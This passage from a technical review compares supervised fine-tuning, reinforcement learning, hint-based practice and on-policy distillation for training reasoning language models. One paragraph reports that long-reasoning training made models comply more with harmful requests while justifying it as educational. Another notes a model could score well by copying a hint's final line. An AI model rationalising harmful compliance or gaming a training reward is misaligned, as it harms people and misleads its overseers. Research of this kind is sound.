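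This did happen in a simulation in which the model was a single bell curve that had to move from old knowledge to a new task. After learning the task, it had lost 64% of its overlap with the old knowledge under forward KL and 70% under reverse KL. The result changed when the model had two bell curves, one already on the old knowledge. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first largely unchanged. Forward KL stretched the second curve and also took probability from the first, which lost 12% of its overlap.

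A real language model has many separate skills, so the second case is probably the better analogy. But the second curve held a quarter of the probability at the start and was fairly close to the new task. The simulated training signal also showed how far each sample was from its target, which a pass-or-fail reward doesn't. When the researchers moved the target further away, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

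Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less. They propose predicting forgetting from how far training has moved the model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. They tested this on a small network that had learned to classify clothes and digits and was then trained to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many equally good solutions. The distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models, it explained 71%.

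On-policy training tends to find a solution close to the original model because it reweights what the model already does. Suppose a model answers wrongly 60% of the time, gives correct answer B 30% of the time and correct answer C 10%. Keeping only the successes and rescaling gives B 75% and C 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest policy to the original that always succeeds, and that under idealised conditions policy gradient converges to the closest successful policy the model can represent. Training on examples from a teacher who always writes C would move the model much further from the original.

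SFT can also stay close to the starting model if the examples are chosen for that. In the digit task, the researchers worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. But a nearby solution exists only if the model already succeeds fairly often. By the measure used in the proof, the closest policy that always succeeds is log(1/p) away from the starting policy, where p is the starting success rate. This distance is 0.9 for a model that succeeds 40% of the time and 13.8 for one that succeeds once in a million tries. Some of the forgetting under SFT may therefore be unavoidable when teaching a model something really new.

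Distance explains only part of the forgetting. Across their two smaller models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting. When trained on MMLU, for example, the smaller Llama model moved further with the large model's responses than with its own, but its scores on other tasks fell less (28.9 points against 34.6).

### Copying the surface

A model can also reproduce the look of a solution without learning the method. The best-known evidence comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed a rule. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used "left"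 and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Starting from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, further training with equal compute gave these results under the changed rules:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
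| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the percentage of single steps the model got right. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept giving compass directions regardless of the prompt, rather than losing the ability to work out directions.

The title is broader than the experiments support. Reinforcement learning failed completely when Chu and colleagues left out the initial SFT, because the model's rambling responses contained no answer to score. It also couldn't fix a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT. The model could also revise its answer after feedback from a checking program, and in the card game, the improvement under the changed rule was about 6 points with ten rounds of checking but only about half a point with one.

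Later work found that SFT can generalise well under better conditions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions that Qwen3-32B had written. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of better mathematics and little or no improvement elsewhere. With more passes, scores on many other tasks first dipped and then rose above the base model's. After eight passes, the results depended heavily on the kind of example:

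| Examples | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

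Countdown involves little mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the transfer probably came from the habit of trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. Weak models can still copy only the surface of the examples. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same mathematics examples learned to write long responses, but its scores improved little or fell on every benchmark.

Training on long reasoning also made all three models that Ren and colleagues tested more likely to comply with harmful requests. Signs that the model was justifying compliance, such as calling a request educational, appeared in 67% of its responses to such requests, compared with 31% after SFT without the reasoning and 6% before training.

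Earlier comparisons also gave SFT much less data than reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse, but it nearly matched reinforcement learning when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had seen, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, which may still contain many good steps, closed the remaining gap. SFT on a mixture of 90% text from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model did better than reinforcement learning.

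That mixture relied mostly on text from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that SFT can replace practice. Some of the original gap may also come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, SFT on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because the scoring program couldn't find the answers.

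The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that poor generalisation may result from unfavourable training conditions rather than a limit of SFT itself. That seems right for capable models trained on good data. The results of Chu and colleagues are better read as a warning about training on examples that all follow one rule.

### Why practice helps without new information

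In one common form of training, which uses human judgements on pairs of responses, the advantage of on-policy data is hard to explain. Developers can train the model on these judgements directly, for example with DPO, or use them to train a reward model that scores the model's own responses. The second method usually works better. But all the reward model's information about human preferences comes from those judgements, and the responses that the model samples contain no new ones. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, the second method can lose some of this information but can't add to it.

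In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that on-policy and off-policy training lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model can express exactly the same preferences as the policy. They then compared the two on summarising online posts. Both versions started from the same preference pairs and model, and both used DPO. For the on-policy version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. On-policy training still produced clearly better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

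A second pass of ordinary DPO didn't close the gap, so extra training steps don't explain the difference. The extra samples also didn't seem to make optimisation easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for on-policy training hardly improved the result.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging is easier to learn than writing. In their maze example, a few routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, each marked as better than any other kind of route, are enough to learn what a good route is. Learning to walk the maze directly takes examples of the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a limited set of judgements may be enough to learn a simple rule for good summaries but not enough to learn how to write them. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

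If this explanation is right, on-policy training should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The researchers tested two such cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and on-policy training helped by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the score measured word overlap with a human-written reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to know that summary and could write it out. On-policy training didn't help at all in that case. Both results fit the explanation, but they come from one task and fairly small models, and two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in other ways too.

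The puzzle doesn't arise in the same form in RLVR, because testing the model's new responses adds information that was not in the training data. The amount depends on how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of 50%, each pass or fail provides one bit. At one in a million, each result provides about 0.00002 bits on average, because it is almost always the expected failure. A single worked example of that rare success provides about 20 bits, the amount needed to pick out something with a probability of one in a million.

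## Adding outside solutions and hints to the model's own practice

Several research groups have added outside solutions to reinforcement learning to get the benefits of SFT with less of the damage. They do this mostly for problems that the model's own attempts fail to solve. Some methods train the model to reproduce the outside text. Others show it the start of a solution and train it only on what it writes next.

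### Importance ratios on someone else's text

GRPO can't simply treat an expert's solution as one more rollout. Suppose the solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.3. The model's probability for the whole text is 0.3^200, or about 10^-105. If the expert gave each token a probability of 0.9, the exact importance ratio is

$$\frac{0.3^{200}}{0.9^{200}} = \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{200} \approx 4\times 10^{-96}$$

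An update multiplied by this number leaves the parameters unchanged, however good the solution is. The correction is still right on average, but only because the expert would very rarely write a text that the model is much more likely to produce than the expert is, and that text would get an enormous weight.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reuse your FLOPs* that the exact ratio for a whole response has prohibitive variance, while clipped ratios for single tokens give a biased result. In the example, each token's ratio is a manageable 1/3, but it ignores how unlikely the model was to reach that point in the text. When Setlur and colleagues trained with clipped token ratios, the gradients were much noisier than in on-policy training and spiked in size.

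The expert's probabilities are also often unknown, and two models may split the same text into different tokens. Developers of mixed methods therefore tend to set the ratio's denominator to 1, as if the expert had been certain of every token. The ratio then equals the model's own probability p for the token, and the gradient on the token's logit is p(1 − p), as in dynamic fine-tuning.

### Expert text beside the model's own rollouts

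*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that adds one expert solution to each group of rollouts. It trains the model on about 45,000 mathematics problems, each with a checked solution from DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, the model writes seven rollouts, and the expert solution is the eighth. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all eight, so the model imitates the expert most where its own attempts fail, without any separate rule. If all seven rollouts fail, the expert solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the expert solution's advantage falls to 0.125, the same as that of the model's own successes.

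With the plain ratio p, this worked well at first and then levelled off near the score of ordinary on-policy training. The updates mostly strengthened expert tokens that the model already found likely, and its attempts soon lost their variety. LUFFY therefore replaces p with p/(p + 0.1) and drops the clipping for expert text. The gradient on the logit becomes

$$\frac{0.1}{(p+0.1)^2}\; p(1-p)$$

CHORD, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, keeps the two kinds of text in separate losses. At each step, the model writes rollouts for one set of problems, and the algorithm takes expert solutions from another set. It then minimises

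$$(1-\mu)\,\text{GRPO loss} + \mu\,\text{SFT loss}$$

In one version, μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, so training shifts gradually from imitation to practice. In the other, μ stays at 0.1 and p(1 − p) weights each expert token's SFT loss. This weight is small for tokens the model already gives a high probability, and also for very unlikely tokens, which could disrupt its existing behavior. Zhang and colleagues chose it because unweighted expert text made the model's output much more random, while weighting by the ratio p alone made the output too uniform. Unlike LUFFY, CHORD uses expert text whether or not the model is failing.

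Leaving aside μ and the advantage, the gradients on an expert token's logit compare as follows:

| Model's probability p | SFT | Plain ratio | LUFFY | CHORD with token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

These methods should help a lot when a solution consists of many steps that are each fairly likely. In the ten-step problem with a 25% chance at each step, the expected on-policy gradient was about 0.0000007 per step, while LUFFY's is 0.15, because the expert text supplies the earlier steps. But if the solution depends on a single token with a probability of one in a million, LUFFY and CHORD barely change that probability. LUFFY's reshaping multiplies the plain gradient by at most ten.

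On a hard set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward fell to zero with on-policy training but rose steadily with LUFFY. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks with LUFFY, compared with 45.5% with on-policy training and 48.2% with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues tested CHORD on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 5,000 expert solutions. On AMC, a set of American competition problems, the version with token weights scored 62.5%, compared with 52.1% for reinforcement learning alone and 58.4% for the best combination of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Its responses averaged 2,444 tokens, up from 659 before training but far short of the expert's 6,132. The version without token weights copied the expert's long-winded style almost completely, averaging 6,081 tokens.

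### Supervised steps on the hardest questions

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, began by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and with reinforcement learning separately, and tracked 1,000 test questions. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the starting model had usually solved. SFT did better on those it had failed eight times out of eight, but it also made the model fail some questions that it had previously solved. Their method, ReLIFT, switches between the two:

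1. Sample eight rollouts per question and make the usual GRPO update.
2. If all eight fail, fetch a solution from a stronger model or a person, check its final answer, and put it in a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds a full batch, take one SFT step on it, with a small entropy bonus.
4. Go back to sampling.

ReLIFT needs no importance ratio, since the outside text enters only through SFT. Its gradient on a token to which the model gives a one-in-a-million probability is therefore close to 1, so it can teach a step that LUFFY would barely teach. SFT steps are frequent early in training, when the model fails many questions, and become rarer as it improves.

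ReLIFT averaged 52.6% across five mathematics benchmarks and one general benchmark, compared with 46.9% for reinforcement learning and 49.0% for SFT. It used about 8,600 expert solutions, while SFT used 46,000. Filling the buffer with questions the model could sometimes solve lowered accuracy and lengthened responses. Taking an SFT step after every reinforcement step made training collapse. DeepSeek-R1 had written all the solutions beforehand, so the experiments didn't test asking people for help during training.

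### A re-test with corrected baselines

The case for mixing rests largely on comparisons with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that software bugs had weakened many of these baselines. To save memory, training programs split a batch into pieces and add up their gradients. In one common set-up of the DeepSpeed library, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimiser. A second bug weighted the pieces wrongly when their lengths differed. LUFFY and ReLIFT ran on other software, so the main bug weakened only the baselines they were compared with.

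Fixing both bugs raised the average SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3% to 54.0%. The corrected SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 57.0% on LUFFY's six mathematics benchmarks. Limozin and colleagues re-ran LUFFY and ReLIFT, which scored 46.3% and 48.8%. The best published score among the five mixed methods they compared was 53.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 43.7% to 21.5%. LUFFY's training reward on Llama stayed almost flat for 500 steps, while reinforcement learning after SFT began with a reward of about 60%.

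So for a developer who already has 46,000 long, checked solutions, mixing them into the model's practice has no demonstrated advantage over training the model on them first. The two re-runs used a single seed each, but the gaps are much larger than the variation between seeds in the baselines. Limozin and colleagues didn't compare CHORD, and we can infer little from their result about a developer who has only a few hundred solutions, or solutions in a style the model can't easily imitate.

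### Starting the solution for the model

Human solutions to competition problems are often of this second kind, because they're short and polished and leave out the searching and checking that a reasoning model does. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on full human solutions to 256 problems it had failed 128 times each. Afterwards, it solved 2.0% of these problems in one try, compared with 13.6% after plain reinforcement learning. They also tried LUFFY with the human solutions but couldn't get it to train stably.

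Their own method, POPE, uses the same solutions only as hints. Before training, they cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and look for the shortest opening from which the base model solves the problem at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Each problem then appears in the training set twice, once alone and once with its opening and an instruction to continue from there. The model writes eight rollouts for each version, and GRPO updates it on those rollouts alone.

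The outside text is now part of the prompt, so the calculation doesn't use its probability of 10^-105. The importance ratio covers only tokens the model has just written, given the same prompt, and stays close to 1.

Qu and colleagues developed POPE after attempts to widen the search with entropy bonuses, a higher clipping limit and pass@k rewards failed. They explain that the higher limit only made the model's output more random. After a rare success, one update lowers the probability of the tokens the model used to favour but isn't enough to teach it the successful solution, and over many updates the randomness builds up. Rewarding pass@k gives some credit to wrong attempts in a group with a success, which narrows the gap in credit between right and wrong attempts just where successes are scarce.

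Adding easier problems also failed here. The easy ones were problems that the base model solved about 30% of the time:

| Training set | Hard problems, 1 try | Hard problems, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| 256 hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% |
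| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the damage to ray interference, a tendency of on-policy training to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, which hinders learning on the others. In a small test that paired a hard problem with an easy one, learning on the hard problem sped up slightly when the easy one was closely related and slowed down badly when it was unrelated. This fits the star-graph experiments, where easier problems helped only if they used the same steps as the hard ones. In a varied set of competition problems, the easier ones mostly don't share steps with the hard ones.

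The table also shows that these problems were not out of the base model's reach. It solved them on 0.6% of tries, and at that success rate, 128 attempts in a row would all fail nearly half the time. Plain reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone brought a large improvement, and hints added about 2 points more with one try and 10 with 16. The strongest evidence for hints is therefore in the last two rows, where training mixed hard problems with others. This is also the most realistic case, since developers rarely train on hard problems alone. With that mixture, hints also raised the 16-try score on HMMT, a difficult student competition, from 60.1% to 70.4%.

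### Why practice with a hint helps without one

POPE never trains the model to write the hint, but practice with hints can still improve the model on the bare problem because it can learn the steps from last to first. In the earlier ten-step problem, with a 25% chance of success at each step, the unaided model succeeds about once in a million attempts. Given the first eight steps, it succeeds about once in 16, often enough to learn from. Once it has mastered the last two steps, a hint of six steps is enough, and so on back to the beginning. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples this kind of practice needs grows only polynomially with the length of the response, while ordinary on-policy training needs exponentially many.

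But POPE uses one fixed hint per problem and doesn't shorten it, so without the hint, the model still has to reach the point where the hint ends. Qu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to do this because they go back over earlier steps. In a rollout that starts from a hint, the model often restates or rechecks the hint, so it also practises from positions it could reach unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as the explanation predicts.

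This can't be the whole explanation. Setlur and colleagues developed a similar method, PrefixRL, and trained models only on problems that came with a prefix, the opening part of a correct solution. The models still improved on problems without a prefix, although this took much longer when all the prefixes were long. On one problem, about 90% of the model's continuations initially relied on the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the prefixes mentioned. Training made that approach less common and made another, initially used in under 2% of attempts, more common. The same shift occurred when the model worked without a prefix. Joining a memorised opening to a practised ending wouldn't produce this shift. Setlur and colleagues conclude that the two versions of a problem share internal representations, so a change learned on one carries over to the other.

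PrefixRL also shows that a model's own solutions can provide the help. Setlur and colleagues picked 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, already trained on long reasoning, had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling from the same model until it solved each problem once. From each solution they cut three prefixes, between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on these along with the problems without prefixes. Even counting the compute for the initial sampling, PrefixRL reached a given training reward with half the compute of SFT on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. SFT on so few solutions left very little variety in the model's attempts. Prefixes written by a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as its own.

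PrefixRL keeps each of these rare successes as a starting point for many more attempts, whereas ordinary training would have used it for one update and then discarded it.

### Training with a hint, testing without one

In *Off-Context GRPO*, giving the model increasingly long openings of the reference solution as hints on hard problems from the MATH data set raised the average reward from 0.091 with no hint to 0.790 with the full solution. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the training reward measures success with the hint, while users will ask the question without it. A model that learned to copy the last line of a long hint would do very well in training but be no better at solving problems without hints.

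Their correction changes the importance ratio. For each token y_t of a rollout written with the hint, it becomes

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{problem},\; y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \text{problem and hint},\; y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}$$

The denominator is the probability the model gave the token when it wrote it with the hint in view, and the numerator is the probability the current model gives it without the hint. If a token was likely only because of the hint, the ratio is small and the token gets little credit. Masking the hint's tokens, as PrefixRL does, has a different effect because the model still learns to write the continuation with the hint in view.

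For whole responses, the effect has a simple form. Let p be the chance of success without the hint and q the chance with it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average multipliers are

$$\text{successes: } \frac{p}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{failures: } \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With p = 0.1% and q = 50%, a success counts for 0.002 of its usual weight and a failure for about 2.

The exact correction therefore cancels most of the hint's benefit. With the hint, the model succeeds with probability q, but the correction weights each success by p/q, so successes contribute p on average, the same as without a hint. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the heavier penalties on failures still teach the model something when p is close to zero. But nearly every unaided response is then a failure, and penalizing all responses equally changes nothing, so the average update from failures also shrinks towards zero.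 The hint reduces the noise in the update without making it larger on average.

In practice, the algorithm corrects one token at a time and clips the result. This departs from the exact correction, but it may be why the method works. Most tokens in a successful rollout are probably about as likely without the hint as with it, so they keep most of their credit.

Agrawal and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on problems each had failed 64 times out of 64, using the shortest hint that had led to a success in eight tries. They built their own versions of POPE and PrefixRL for comparison. The benchmark figures are one-try averages over three sets of mathematics problems:

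| Model size | Benchmarks: GRPO | Benchmarks: PrefixRL | Benchmarks: POPE | Benchmarks: Off-Context GRPO | Hard training problems: POPE | Hard training problems: Off-Context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.8% | 28.4% | 30.3% | 31.7% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 3 billion | 23.5% | 23.4% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 19.4% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Off-Context GRPO had the best benchmark average at every size, and PrefixRL fell below plain GRPO on the two smaller models. Smaller models may be worse at carrying over what they learn with a hint to problems without one. But POPE did better on the hard problems every time, and with the 3-billion-parameter model the correction removed nearly all of the improvement. We would expect this if the correction withholds credit for successes the model couldn't have had on its own. The gaps are modest, and only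 the largest model had more than one training run. With 16 tries, the benchmark averages of Off-Context GRPO and plain GRPO differed by less than 2 points at every size.

### Teacher help at the edge of ability

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used far less outside text. Each round starts by sampling 256 responses to every training problem, three times over, and recording when the first correct one appears. They pick ten problems that the model first solves after a little more than 32 tries, and ten that are slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20, with explicit planning, checking and alternative approaches. They train the model briefly on these solutions with SFT, then with GRPO on a range of problems chosen so that enough of them are hard but still solvable.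 They ran three rounds on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 538 test problems went unsolved in 256 tries before training. After training, the models solved 226 of these. The total unsolved fell to 350, so they must have failed on 38 problems they had solved before. Luck alone doesn't explain such a lopsided result, which contrasts with the losses that Yue and colleagues found after ordinary RLVR.

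The improvement was not uniform. Qwen3-8B did better with ordinary RLVR on AIME 2025 and MATH500, and Llama's pass@256 on AIME 2025 stayed at 20.0%, which is no better than guessing at random 256 times. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH500 with one try, although Zhu and colleagues measured more than 90% for the smaller Qwen3-4B on the same kind of problem. The test set-up probably cut off or misread many of Qwen3-8B's answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models learning to finish and present a solution, which 20 examples could plausibly teach, though they are less likely to have taught the mathematics behind 226 problems.

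### What the help has to contain

All these methods need at least one correct solution to each problem they help with, or a teacher that can write one. This requirement is easy to meet for mathematics training sets, because most competition problems come with a human solution. LUFFY, CHORD and ReLIFT need more than this, since their experiments used long worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. POPE can use a short human solution, because the model only has to understand the opening of the solution, not imitate it.

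The model must also be able to solve the rest of the problem once it has the hint. Qu and colleagues expect hints to fail when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. They think training on the solution text itself may then be unavoidable, although this risks memorisation.

If nobody has a solution, it may still be possible to get one as PrefixRL does, by sampling from the model until it succeeds. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the compute may be worth spending once for a solution that training can reuse. At one in a billion, this is infeasible, and if no person or model has solved the problem, there is no solution to take a prefix from.

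## A teacher that grades the model's own attempts

A stronger model can also help without writing any solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student learns only from its own text, as in RLVR, but a teacher model grades every token of that text. RLVR gives only one score per response. Comparing the two methods can therefore show how much of the limit on learning new skills comes from the model's own sampling and how much from the sparse reward.

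### One round of training

Thinking Machines describes the procedure in four steps:

1. The student writes a response, and the program records the probability the student gave each token.
2. The teacher processes the same prompt and response in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of those tokens at the same point.
3. Each token gets its own advantage, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
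4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely.

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If the student gives it 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is +1.4. These updates, averaged over the student's choices, reduce the reverse KL between the two models at each point in the text. Other versions compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, instead of only for the token the student wrote.

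In one example from Thinking Machines, the question is how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, so those tokens got large penalties. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from the arithmetic before it.

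A failed attempt therefore still produces hundreds of scores. In the earlier ten-step problem, the student makes the right choice at each step a quarter of the time, and a teacher that recognises good steps can reward each of those choices, even though the student almost never solves the whole problem. So when success is rare only because a problem has many steps, the sparse reward is the main obstacle, and grading every token largely removes it. But if the student almost never samples one essential token, that is still an obstacle.

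Thinking Machines tested the value of these extra scores by training Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then using the trained model to teach the original. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, while the reinforcement learning had taken 70. Thinking Machines estimates that the student's training used 50 to 100 times less compute. But this estimate excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, and the student could already produce the kind of text the teacher wrote. The result suggests that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, and that passing the strategy on takes much less.

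### Cost, accuracy and current use

The best-known comparison comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team began with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher-written text, then trained it further on mathematics and code in two ways:

| Further training | AIME 2024, 1 try | AIME 2024, 64 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 64 tries | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
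| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better one-try accuracy in a tenth of the computing time. The Qwen team also concluded that distillation expanded what the student could solve, because only distillation raised the scores when the student had 64 tries at each problem. But each of those increases came from solving one more problem.

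Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 teacher-written responses. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% with SFT alone would take about 2 million responses. That would use 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the responses already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. The estimate comes from extending a trend line, on the assumption that progress would not stall.

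Several developers used this method in 2026 to combine specialist models into one. They trained a separate copy of a model for each field, then had a single student write responses and sent each one to the specialist in its field for grading. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven of these teachers, and its developers switched off all task rewards during this stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has twelve, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) has five. The KAT-Coder team chose this method over averaging the specialists' parameters or running SFT on one field after another, because those methods often damage one field while improving another. However, training on the student's own text may not be essential here. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that well-tuned training on teacher-written text worked as well for text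 specialists built from the same base.

### Facts and skills

A higher benchmark score doesn't show whether the student learned something new from the teacher or got better at using what it already knew. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) built an artificial task that distinguishes these two cases.

The facts are 25 lookup tables. Each table assigns a randomly chosen digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so a model can only memorise the entries. To combine two four-digit numbers, the model looks up each pair of corresponding digits in turn. Under one table, for example, 1234 and 5678 give 9025.

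The skill is to carry out several lookups in the right order. Write a ∘ b for combining two numbers with some table. The calculations then come in two forms:

$$\text{chain: } ((a\circ b)\circ c)\circ d \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } (a\circ b)\circ(c\circ d)$$

In a chain, each step uses the result just before it. In a tree, the model has to work out one branch, then another, and then go back for the first branch's result. The main tests used seven lookups on eight numbers.

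Tang and Yang used four models from three families, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each on 20 of the tables and on chains. From this student they made three teachers, which also learned the other five tables, or trees, or both. An unchanged copy of the student served as a control teacher. The students then trained on their own responses with reverse KL, computed over the whole vocabulary. After training, their average accuracy was:

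| What the teacher knew | Test | 1 try | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Trees of shapes that neither model had practised | 79.10% | 88.11% |
| Five new tables | One calculation with a new table | 13.12% | 15.74% |
| Five new tables | Chains that use only new tables | 0.54% | 2.58% |

With the control teacher, students scored 0.72% on the unseen trees and 0.03% on the new tables. So the students learned a general way to handle trees and much less about the new tables.

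As with Yuan and colleagues' nested string functions, the skill may not have been completely new, since fine-tuning on chains alone may have hidden an existing ability to handle brackets. But the starting students solved only 0.2% to 1.8% of the unseen trees, so training with a pass-or-fail reward would have had few successes to reinforce.

The title also makes the result on facts sound more absolute than it is. An answer counts only if all four digits are right. If a student gets each digit right 60% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 0.6^4, or 13%, of the time. The average student may therefore have learned a fair part of the tables. Tang and Yang print one error in which the student got three of the four digits right, writing 0135 instead of 8135.

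They also tested Qwen3-4B on real questions. A teacher that had memorised the answers to 809 questions about events in 2026 scored 84.55% on them. The student scored 11.25% before distillation and 9.64% after, although it had practised on the same questions. On 201 new mathematics problems, a teacher that scored 43.78% raised the student's score from 17.41% to 23.88%, a gain of 13 problems. This is weaker evidence that skill transfers, because distillation from the teacher that had memorised only facts also raised the student's score by 4 problems.

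### Why the direction of the KL matters

Forward KL averages the gap between the models over the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL averages it over the student's. For a single next token v, with teacher π_T and student π_θ, the pushes on the student's logit are

$$\text{forward: } \pi_T(v)-\pi_\theta(v) \qquad \text{reverse: } \pi_\theta(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}+\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\right]$$

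The reverse push has the student's own probability in front, so it is tiny for any token the student hardly ever writes.

Suppose the next token is one of ten digits. The teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.999, the student gives it 0.0001, and each spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The forward push on the right digit is 0.999 − 0.0001, or about 1. For the reverse push, the log ratio is 9.2 and the KL is 6.9, so the push is 0.0001 × (9.2 + 6.9), or about 0.0016. The reverse push on the wrong digits is also tiny. The student gives them nearly all its probability, but the teacher rates them all equally unlikely, so reverse KL doesn't favour one over another.

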